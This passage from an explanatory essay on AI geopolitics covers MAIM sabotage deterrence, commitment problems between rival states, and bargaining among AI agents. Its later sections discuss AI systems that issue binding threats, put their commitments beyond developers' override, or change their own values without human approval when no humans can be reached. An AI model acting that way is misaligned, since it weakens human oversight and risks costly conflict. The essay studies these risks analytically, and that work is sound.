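| No threat (every builder carries on) | −20 | −20 |
| 10% | −5.6 | −14 |
| 25% | −8 | −20 |
| 100% | −20 | −50 |

The threatener does best with a risk just above 1/11. At that risk, the threat is worth making even if seven in ten builders defy it. Nobody knows the real values, and the result is especially sensitive to how much the builder values stopping. A builder that expects its rival to build superintelligence instead will value stopping at less than 0. If it values stopping at −20, it will carry on unless the risk is above 27 per cent, which is more than the threatener in the example will accept.

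### Who controls the risk?

The calculation assumes that the threatener can choose *r*. Schelling imagined a box that would make this possible. It held a roulette wheel that would start a war with a known probability each day, and its owner could not switch it off until the other side gave in. Governments have no such box, though handing the decision to software might come close.

A state that threatens sabotage can choose the first step on the MAIM ladder, but it can't choose how the state building the AI responds. If Chinese hackers ruined an American training run, the United States might only protest. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The United States could go further and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, and then China might be the one to back down.

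After a few such exchanges, both sides' forces would be on alert and a false alarm could do more damage. Schelling described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper further down, where neither the person on it nor anyone watching can tell exactly when he will slip. He also thought of the Western forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each more likely than the last to set off general war, which is a fair description of the MAIM ladder too.

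So neither side controls the risk. This helps make the threat credible, since a leader who would never choose nuclear war might still take a step that could lead to one. But it also means nobody can keep the risk between 9 and 25 per cent, or even find out whether it falls in that range.

The stabilising measures (remote data centres, agreed steps and hacking instead of missiles) all make disaster less likely, but Schelling warned that too much safety can weaken a threat. If *r* falls below 1/11, fear of disaster will no longer stop the builder, and only successful sabotage will.

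### Seeing the rival's progress

A state also has to know what its rival is building. Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways to get this wrong. American spies might not notice a new kind of model in China until it was too late. Or they might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and prompt an attack.

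Satellite images can reveal data centres but not better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Spies would have to watch at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some at several sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than they could report it. Spying can also make the rivalry worse, because an agent with enough access to measure a lab's progress could also steal its work.

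Both kinds of error weaken the threat. If the threatener detects only half of all projects, the risk to a detected project must double, to about 18 per cent, to deter builders as strongly. False alarms do more harm because they also hit builders who have stopped. Suppose a builder who stops still faces a 5 per cent risk of disaster from a mistaken attack. The risk of carrying on must then be above 14 per cent to deter the builder, while the threatener will accept a risk of only about 19 per cent if half of builders defy the threat. Once the risk from false alarms passes roughly 7 per cent, any threat large enough to deter the builder is more than the threatener will accept.

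Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. The first point is true, but a threat that depends on good information still fails without it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis calls the second point circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to use that threat to get them. To avoid this, it would have to threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unconnected with AI. That is possible, but much closer to war than disrupting one dangerous project.

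Even a well-informed state needs to decide when to act. Companies automate AI research gradually, so there is no single, unmistakable event like a nuclear launch to respond to. MIRI adds that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task and can extend a model's abilities considerably after training it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the intelligence recursion is a trigger. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation without human help, and that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power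 grid.

Ambiguity probably deters in that case, but a rival gives up almost nothing by staying well away from the American power grid. A company would have to give up work it considers normal to stay well away from an undefined level of automation, so it has a reason to find out how far it can go. A recursion is a clearer trigger, but it comes late. MIRI thinks waiting for it would leave very little margin for error, since some people expect it to move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond.

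### Is delay enough?

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to the last good saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit, according to MIRI. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

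Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A builder that gives in to the threat loses its programme, as does one that defies the threat and suffers a successful attack. If losing the programme is the worst that can happen, the builder might as well defy the threat.

This is correct, but the chance of sabotage and the risk of disaster can together make a threat both effective and credible. Let *s* be the chance that an attack ends the project for good and *r* the chance that it causes a disaster; otherwise the builder succeeds. With the same values as before, the builder does better to stop if *r* is above (1 − *s*)/11, and the threatener would rather attack than let the builder succeed if *r* is below *s*/4. If an attack has an even chance of ending the project, any risk of disaster between about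 4.5 and 12.5 per cent meets both conditions. The threatener then needs no special commitment, because it would want to attack if the builder continued. If the chance of ending the project is less than about 27 per cent, no level of risk meets both conditions.

The argument therefore depends on how hard it is to sabotage AI development. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an online essay, says that we have no idea how hard this is, and that the will to strike depends on the ability to do so. If one drone could shut down a rival's programme, leaders would find it much easier to threaten an attack than if they had to send an army.

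Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it only delays a project. A builder that fears sabotage must spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose safer methods if the threats target the riskiest ones. If it refuses to negotiate and fortifies its data centres, other states learn what it intends. These benefits are real, and a delay of a year or two could be valuable if governments used it to reach an agreement. But the original paper made a stronger claim, that a state seeking an AI monopoly must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is nearly finished.

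A builder can also make sabotage harder by hiding its project or spreading it over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is impractical for now. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one. It would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and be very hard to cool or expand. Rivals could sabotage it during construction or make a different threat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

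Wildeford and Delaney are less sure this will last, because developers may learn to train models across many smaller sites. Cutting the power also might not work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper examines how American authorities could shut down an AI system on American soil, and finds that even locating the hardware might be difficult. A foreign government could use more violent means, but it would know even less about where the hardware is.

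Better protection against sabotage would not necessarily make anyone safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that favours deterrence over racing, concedes that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone. A state could then no longer start with a quiet cyberattack, and would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another nuclear power.

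### Deterrence or compellence?

Hendrycks and his co-authors call MAIM a form of deterrence. By Schelling's test, whether it is depends on who has to act next. If nobody has started an intelligence recursion and a state demands only that its rival not start one, the state making the threat can wait, and MAIM is deterrence. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and AI systems already help to improve other AI systems. A state that wanted to prevent superintelligence with any margin of safety would have to tell its rival to stop or redirect work already under way.

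It would also have to make the rival admit inspectors. And when Hendrycks and Khoja describe what to do about a determined builder, they recommend interventions that grow more severe as it continues, which is compellence. So MAIM is deterrence at the last step, the start of a recursion, and compellence for most of the work that leads there. (A Chinese strategist might not draw the distinction. According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, *weishe*, the usual Chinese word for deterrence, often covers both in military texts.)

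This matters because compellence is harder than deterrence, and the timing here makes it harder still. Suppose the threatener keeps up its sabotage until the builder stops, and each week brings a 1 per cent risk of disaster. A builder who needs ten more weeks faces a total risk of 9.6 per cent and should stop, while one who needs nine faces 8.6 per cent and should finish. This pressure weakens as the project nears completion, so a threatener should begin early, when it has the least evidence that the project is dangerous.

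The builder also needs to know that it will be safe if it stops. If it expects the threatener to go on and win the race, a risk that would otherwise make it stop may not be enough. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably agree to limit its own, and that sabotaging them while racing ahead would provoke the United States to escalate. MAIM therefore requires some restraint from the threatener too. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace the threats with restraint.

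### What would show that states believe the threat?

Delaney estimates a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He sees a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China will then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but each concerns something an observer could look for.

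The motive would show up in what Chinese leaders say and plan. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If official Chinese documents began to treat recursive self-improvement by American AI as a threat to China's survival, that would be evidence of the motive.

On the second point, MIRI asked in April 2025 why no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress were visible yet, apart from export controls. Their apparent absence is only weak evidence against MAIM, because covert sabotage is designed to look like an ordinary fault, and training runs often fail on their own. But a government that meant its threat as a deterrent would want its rival to know about it. It would name the activity it would not tolerate, and officials with authority over the armed forces would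 repeat the message in private.

The last is the hardest to judge. Fortifying data centres shows that a builder expects an attack, but not that it will give way. Some American analysts now recommend such protection. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, want governments to disperse data centres because they have become military targets, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. If Washington follows this advice, it will take sabotage seriously but reject the mutual vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

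Better evidence would be a concession that required a real sacrifice, such as cancelling a training run or opening a data centre to foreign inspectors. Even then, Delaney suggests, an American government that gave in might say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. Historians would need records of what its leaders said to one another before they decided to tell whether the threat had caused the slowdown.

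## The case for restraint and reassurance

The debate over MAIM is mostly about threats and whether a rival would believe them. Schelling thought the assurance that goes with a threat was just as necessary, and several researchers now think AI strategists have neglected it. They worry that China, for example, might attack American AI projects even if the United States meant it no harm, because the American government cannot credibly promise to leave China alone once it is strong enough to do otherwise.

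### Why a rising state's promise is hard to believe

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can offer its neighbour a fair deal today, but no court will hold it to that deal tomorrow, when it can demand more.

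In an example with invented numbers, two states share something worth 10 a year for ten years. A war would cost each of them 10, and the winner would keep the whole thing for the remaining years. Each state has an even chance of winning this year, but from next year the rising state's chance will be 80 per cent. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 40 (half of 100, less 10 for the war). If it waits, a war next year will be worth only 8 to it (a fifth of the remaining 90, less 10), so the rising state can then take everything except 8. Even if the rising state gives up its whole share this year, the declining state gets 10 now and 8 later, for a total of 18. It therefore attacks, although an even split without war would have given each state 50.

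In this example, any rise in the stronger state's chances above about 56 per cent leads to war. But if war cost each side 50, attacking now would be worth nothing and the declining state would wait. In Fearon's own version, which has no final year, the declining state attacks if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than *c*(1 − δ)². Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that both states put on next year compared with this one.

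The declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept, even though neither state has misunderstood the other. It need not expect a later attack. Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise never to push Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but it would have had every reason to do so once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

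In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced several kinds of war to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. He also pointed out that better information does not always make war less likely. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it, mainly because of the commitment problem.

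### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define restraint as a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it had AI that would let it "easily trample them". A restrained United States could still build such AI and get far ahead. They argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest, because a war with China would harm the country severely even if it won.

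They see two main difficulties. Penalties that look large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich and powerful. Intentions also change, because governments change and because people who never wanted to dominate the world might want to once they could.

These difficulties rule out some of the usual ways to prove good faith. A state that mobilises its army shows that it is serious, because a bluffer might not be willing to spend the money. Restraint is harder to prove this way, because a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would also spend the money. It would gain even more than an honest government from avoiding an early attack.

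A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise could work better. In Patell and Guest's basic model, this works if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from domination. Rivals still could not tell whether a government was aggressive, since both kinds would make the promise, but both would also keep it. Public opinion is unlikely to impose a penalty that large. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary and made the country stronger, and foreign governments might no longer be able to retaliate.

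Several measures could still help in the near term, especially in combination:

- Regular diplomacy would let Chinese officials notice if American aims were changing, though private assurances cost nothing to give.
- AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a system should behave.
- The president could appoint people with a record of restraint to oversee the most secret weapons.
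- The Pentagon now reports some secret programmes to only a few members of Congress. It could stop using that exemption for weapons developed with AI.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike.

The last would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI weapons could alarm the rival they were meant to reassure, by suggesting that such weapons are on the way.

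The amount of reassurance a rival needs depends on what it already believes. Patell and Guest think a believable commitment would be hardest to make if the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage from AI. It might then require technical breakthroughs as well as a great deal of policy effort. They think a rival is more likely to be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to gain it, and whether the United States would abuse it.

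Suppose China would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that the United States would gain the advantage and use it against China. If China is sure that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States must convince it that the chance of the advantage being used against it is at most 10 per cent. But if China sees a 50 per cent chance that the advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, it sees only a 25 per cent chance of the United States gaining the advantage. The United States then needs to convince China only that, if it did gain the advantage, the chance of using it against China would be at most 40 per cent. A rival that expects to catch up also needs the promise of restraint to last only until it has caught up.

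This is a good reason to start now, but the uncertainty will probably shrink as a project gets closer to success. Measures that are enough today could then fail just when an attack is most tempting.

### A smaller or slower shift in power

Promises are easier to believe if the coming shift in power is small. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon now argues that AI will change the nuclear balance less than many people expect. An attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared nuclear state would need thousands of steps to go right in an operation it could not test beforehand. The defender could add decoys, keep its command systems off any network, or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by much richer countries, despite its tiny economy.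 If Fearon is right, a nuclear state could still defend its most important interests after losing the AI race, so it would have much less reason to start a war to prevent that loss.

But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller notes in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. Mueller therefore advises whichever state is ahead not to oversell AI's military potential, though he recognises that companies looking for investors have reason to oversell it.

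Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge slowly, through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that neither side will face a single moment of total defeat. His proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also watch foreign AI projects closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. It would put most of its effort into making American society harder to damage, through stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery and protection for power grids and data centres. Mazarr prefers this to MAIM, which he thinks gets nuclear deterrence backwards by relying on a constant threat to strike first.

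If Mazarr is right about the pace of change, Powell's mechanism is much weaker, because rivals have time to adjust their bargains as power changes. Mazarr admits that a single profound threshold could change this. Parts of his plan also conflict, because hiding and dispersing data centres protects them from attack but makes it harder for China to check what the United States is doing. Mueller sees the same conflict in any strategy that combines defence with reassurance, because a state cannot be both as well protected and as vulnerable as possible.

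Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, relies less on promises. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack does not have to fire in a hurry. In the same way, a United States that could cope with a Chinese breakthrough would have less reason to attack China to prevent one. This does little to solve the commitment problem in the other direction, since China would be no surer of American intentions and would have to become resilient too.

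### Knowledge in return for restraint

A state that is ahead could also offer its rival benefits in exchange for an end to racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

In the model, each state decides in each period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery, and may cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting gain for the state that finds it and a lasting loss for the other. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so its lead stays the same. It keeps the final discovery, transformative AI. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

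The pact can enforce itself, but sometimes only if the lead is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to overtake. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race, so it keeps its discoveries to itself. In one of Stafford and Trager's cases, the pact holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard breaks it, and with a lead of three or more, the leader does. Other values in the model allow a wider range of leads. A lead can be too large for the pact when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning would go on doing research. When they are worth less, any sufficiently large lead prevents a race, sometimes without any sharing.

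Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the pact can't be sustained at any size of lead, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

Paying the laggard in cash would be simpler, but the deal can unravel. A laggard that takes money and stops its research falls further behind, until it poses no threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing before the payments end. The leader can foresee that too and will stop paying even earlier, so the deal never begins. Sharing knowledge avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to rejoin the race. The pact can then survive even if the leader cannot inspect the laggard's laboratories, for example when accidents would be very harmful or transformative AI is a long way off.

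Stafford and Trager's historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The American and Soviet governments first agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, and the final treaty also promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. About forty countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. It is hard to say how much the bargain contributed to this gap, because alliances protected many of the other countries, and some studies find that civilian help made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

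The model is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows how to count discoveries, or whether a six-month lead amounts to one discovery or three. A more serious problem is that the laggard in the model can only race or stop, not attack. A real state that expected its rival's victory to ruin it might prefer war to a pact that guarantees that victory. The leader would still need to make a believable promise about what it will do after it wins.

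### Promises that have to survive superintelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, think no such promise is possible, because states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. A government could sincerely promise restraint, build the system, and then find that nobody could punish it for changing its mind. Patell and Guest accept that this is a serious problem for ordinary promises. The best replies try to limit what the stronger state will be able to do, so that less depends on its intentions.

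The United States could share control by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, whereas a cash deposit would eventually have to be returned, and an aggressive government could wait to get it back before attacking. The United States might try to recapture the chips, but it would have to do so while attacking the adversary. It is harder to know whether losing the chips would outweigh the gains from domination. Mueller suggests a milder form of shared control, in which several countries develop AI together. Even a group without China might reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to moderate American behaviour.

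Technical limits would come closer to Schelling's driver who locks his steering wheel. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Such a weapon would have to detect an attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would only have to detect its own location, which is easier. Another device would automatically lock important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a roughly similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

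Developers could also try to build AI that refuses to help dominate other countries, but they cannot yet make systems refuse requests reliably. A rival would have to verify the limits on every system it knew about and make sure there were no secret systems. Even a system with reliable limits might help design a successor without them, or invent something that people could use as a weapon without its help.

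The remaining reply is to share the capability itself. Fearon observed that a rising state can gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, because this may avert an attack. European powers used to do something similar, letting the others make compensating gains when one of them gained territory. If the United States shared enough models or chips to prevent a large gap from opening, China would not have to trust a promise from a much stronger state. Shared knowledge is also hard to take back, although the leader would have to keep sharing as older models went out of date.

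Sharing the technology deals with the commitment problem most directly, but the leader has to give up much of what it was racing for. Mueller adds that shared technology can make a rival better at attacking. Fearon's own main fear about advanced AI is that it will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, so a government that shared its best models with Beijing would still want both governments to keep those models from almost everyone else.

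## When AI systems make the commitments

Software may be better than governments at keeping promises, since a program carries out its instructions until somebody changes them. AI systems that negotiate for companies and states, or for themselves, could therefore make commitments faster and more firmly than people can. This would make their promises more believable, but also their threats, and two such systems might commit to incompatible demands.

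### The race to commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that judge every option only by its expected consequences and ignore how they came to face it. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because once a rival has made a credible threat, giving in usually has the best expected consequences, however unfair the threat. A concern for reputation normally limits this, since a child who hands over his lunch money today will probably have to do it again tomorrow. But if a single encounter matters enough, reputation may not restrain the agents, and each gains by committing before the other. In this commitment race, all of them may commit too early, and their commitments may clash.

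Suppose two agents have to divide 10. Each can either bind itself to demand 8 or wait. If both wait, they split evenly. If only one commits, the other sees this and accepts the remaining 2, since it would otherwise get nothing. If both commit, their demands add up to more than 10, and both get nothing.

| | B waits | B commits to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A commits to 8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

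Let *q* be the chance that the rival has already committed. Committing is worth 8(1 − *q*) on average, and waiting is worth 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*. Committing therefore pays unless *q* is above 60 per cent. If each agent commits exactly 60 per cent of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. They then clash in 36 per cent of cases and average 3.2 each, although they could have had 5. (This is the game of Chicken with different numbers.)

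Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean before learning of the rival's commitments, not earlier by the clock. An agent gives way to whatever commitments it knows about when it chooses, so one that studies its rival before committing may find that it has already lost. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, describes how slow verification could make this worse in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

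People seldom ruin themselves this way, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might be different. Few people could commit themselves to lifelong revenge, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. Rivals might be able to inspect that code, which would make the commitment easier to believe. Some AIs could be harder to retaliate against than any person. An AI that doesn't expect to meet many others as powerful as itself also has little reason to protect its reputation. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but the threats did no harm because she had no way to bind herself to carry them out.

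Kokotajlo called these claims "vaguely stated and weakly held". They depend on an AI controlling its own code, but at present developers can retrain or replace a model. For an AI's commitment to be credible, a rival would have to believe that the developers won't intervene, just as Schelling's house buyer needs the seller to believe that nobody will cancel the bet. An AI might address this by handing the negotiation to a simpler program whose instructions others can audit, but it would still have to show that neither it nor its developers could override that program.

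### Waiting, or choosing a policy in advance

Agents would benefit as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing early, while it still knows little. In the example, an agent that is known to wait gets a payoff of 2 against every rival that takes advantage of it. Kokotajlo doesn't think greater intelligence would solve the problem, because the race pushes an AI to commit before it has become wise. He also considers the objection that an AI foolish enough to fall for the argument for committing early would fall for many other arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

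An agent could instead choose a policy before it learns anything about its rival, and then keep to it. Decision theorists call such an agent "updateless". It does what looked best at the start, even if something it has since learned makes another action look better. Suppose an updateless agent has decided to accept 2 from a committed rival only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise to let both get nothing. A rival that commits gets 4.8 on average, less than the 5 it would get from an even split. A rival that knows the policy therefore has no reason to commit, and the agent can safely learn anything about its rival.

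The policy fails against a rival that would have committed anyway, because the agent averages 1.2 instead of the 2 it could have had by giving in. If more than about 79 per cent of rivals are like this, the agent would do better by always giving in. So the right policy depends on what the agent believed at the start, when it knew least, and two agents that started with different beliefs may each stand firm where the other expected it to yield. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents could race to do that too. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

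Even a policy of punishing only bullies can lead to war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both adopt this policy but use different formulas to decide what counts as bullying. Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and one of them has no use for more than 5. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains, gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, here two thirds, so the agent with the limit gets about 3.3 and the other about 6.7. Schelling's bargainers needed one conspicuous answer, but these formulas give two. If each agent adopts the formula that favours it, their demands add up to 11.7 and each regards the other as the bully.

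### Programs that read each other's code

A commitment can also depend on what the other side has committed to. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing their own program.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program. A similar program for dividing 10 would demand 5 from an exact copy of itself and 8 from any other program. Any other program could get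 at most 2 from it, so a player who expects to meet it does best by submitting it too.

A program that always demands 8 is also in equilibrium with one that always gives in, so the players still have to settle on an equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates the problem with two people whose AI assistants must agree on a time to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get nothing.

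One possible program insists on its owner's favourite slot and accepts no other. A more flexible program also requests its owner's favourite, but accepts the other slot if the other program insists. If these are the only two choices, insisting is better whenever the chance that the other program is flexible is above one in four. Both people may well believe the chance is that high, in which case both submit programs that insist, and they never meet. The programs can read each other perfectly, but this doesn't help because each owner had to choose a program without knowing the other's choice.

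Adding an escape clause might not help either. Each AI could commit to demanding 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But a rival that reads the clause can exploit it by demanding more, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, so each AI has a reason to leave the clause out.

These results also assume that players can read each other's programs exactly. This is plausible for a smart contract (a short program that carries out a transaction automatically) or for a law that binds one country to cut emissions if others pass similar laws. It is much less plausible for a large neural network, whose developers cannot reliably predict its behaviour from its code.

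### Making conflict less costly

If agents cannot always avoid a clash, they might at least make it less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, and sometimes leaves at least one better off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, gave the idea its first formal treatment. It does not require agents to agree on what is fair. Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war. Neither country's prospects change, except that nobody dies. (They would still have to agree on what those chances are.)

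Caspar Oesterheld proposed an older version of the idea, the surrogate goal, in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Developers might build an AI whose goals include not being squirted with a water gun, and that would concede as much to avoid this as to avoid being destroyed. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI could then use a water gun, which is cheaper than a missile. The AI would give in as often as before, but when it refused, it would be squirted instead of destroyed.

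Agents can also agree to renegotiate if their demands clash. Suppose A and B are negotiating over the values of a superintelligent successor. A demands a half share, while B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, they would make the same demands, but each agent's program would then propose that both sides try to seize control without any doomsday device. Because the proposals match, they would do that, and B would not set off the device.

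But agents might disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept in place of a clash, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a rule picks one of the shared outcomes. A player can safely list an outcome that gives the rival no more than the rival would have got by giving in completely, since this doesn't reward the rival for holding out. If both players list such outcomes, each gets at least as much as it would from its worst efficient deal. A deal is efficient if neither player could do better without hurting the other. In the meeting example, both would get 1. If 8 and 2 is the most unequal deal available in the division of 10, two agents that both demand 8 would get at least 2 each. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024)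 proved in an earlier version of the paper that renegotiation cannot guarantee anything better.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The players choose their programs independently, without having seen each other's choice.
- They can read each other's programs exactly and know what every outcome is worth to the other.
- Each is certain that a rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the programs don't agree on a new outcome, the rival must act as it would have if renegotiation had never been an option.
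- Each is also certain that adding these fallback outcomes to its own list won't lead the rival to offer worse ones.
- A player that expects to do equally well with or without renegotiation chooses to renegotiate.

The certainty about punishment is probably the hardest to justify. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a rival would have no reason to punish a program that treats it no worse than before. But the players might also change their demands because they expect a softer landing. In the division of 10, suppose that two agents who both demand 8 now get 2 each instead of nothing. If they still commit 60 per cent of the time, their average rises from 3.2 to 3.9. But committing is now worth 8 − 6*q*, which is more than the 5 − 3*q* from waiting unless the rival is certain to have committed. Both agents will therefore always commit, and both will get 2. The safety net has left them worse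 off. (This doesn't contradict the theorem, which takes each player's beliefs about the other as given.)

The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger, and expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only from rivals who don't inflate their demands because of it. The Center is unsure how to define an inflated demand. One test is whether an agent demands what it would if its rival had refused to take part. Another is whether it demands what it would if it had known beforehand that the rival would refuse. The agents that always demand 8 pass the first test, because they choose their demand without knowing whether the rival will take part, but they fail the second, because they would have demanded 8 less often if they had known the safe Pareto improvement wouldn't apply.

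The agenda lists other unsolved problems. One of the paper's algorithms offers a fallback to rivals however hard they bargain, which encourages exploitation. Agents might also judge each other by crude signs, such as whether a rival uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder with those that do. If one agent commits before the other, the incentives may change. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds in that case, but the group still has to check this.

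It may also be impossible to verify how a rival would have behaved in other circumstances. Surrogate goals might avoid this problem, because a rival would only need to confirm that the AI's goals had changed. But they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

The group thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, unless some earlier decision prevents it. Developers might, for example, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. Developers may be reluctant to add one, since the rule is supposed to prevent an AI from rewriting its own values while nobody is watching.

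### Automated nuclear threats

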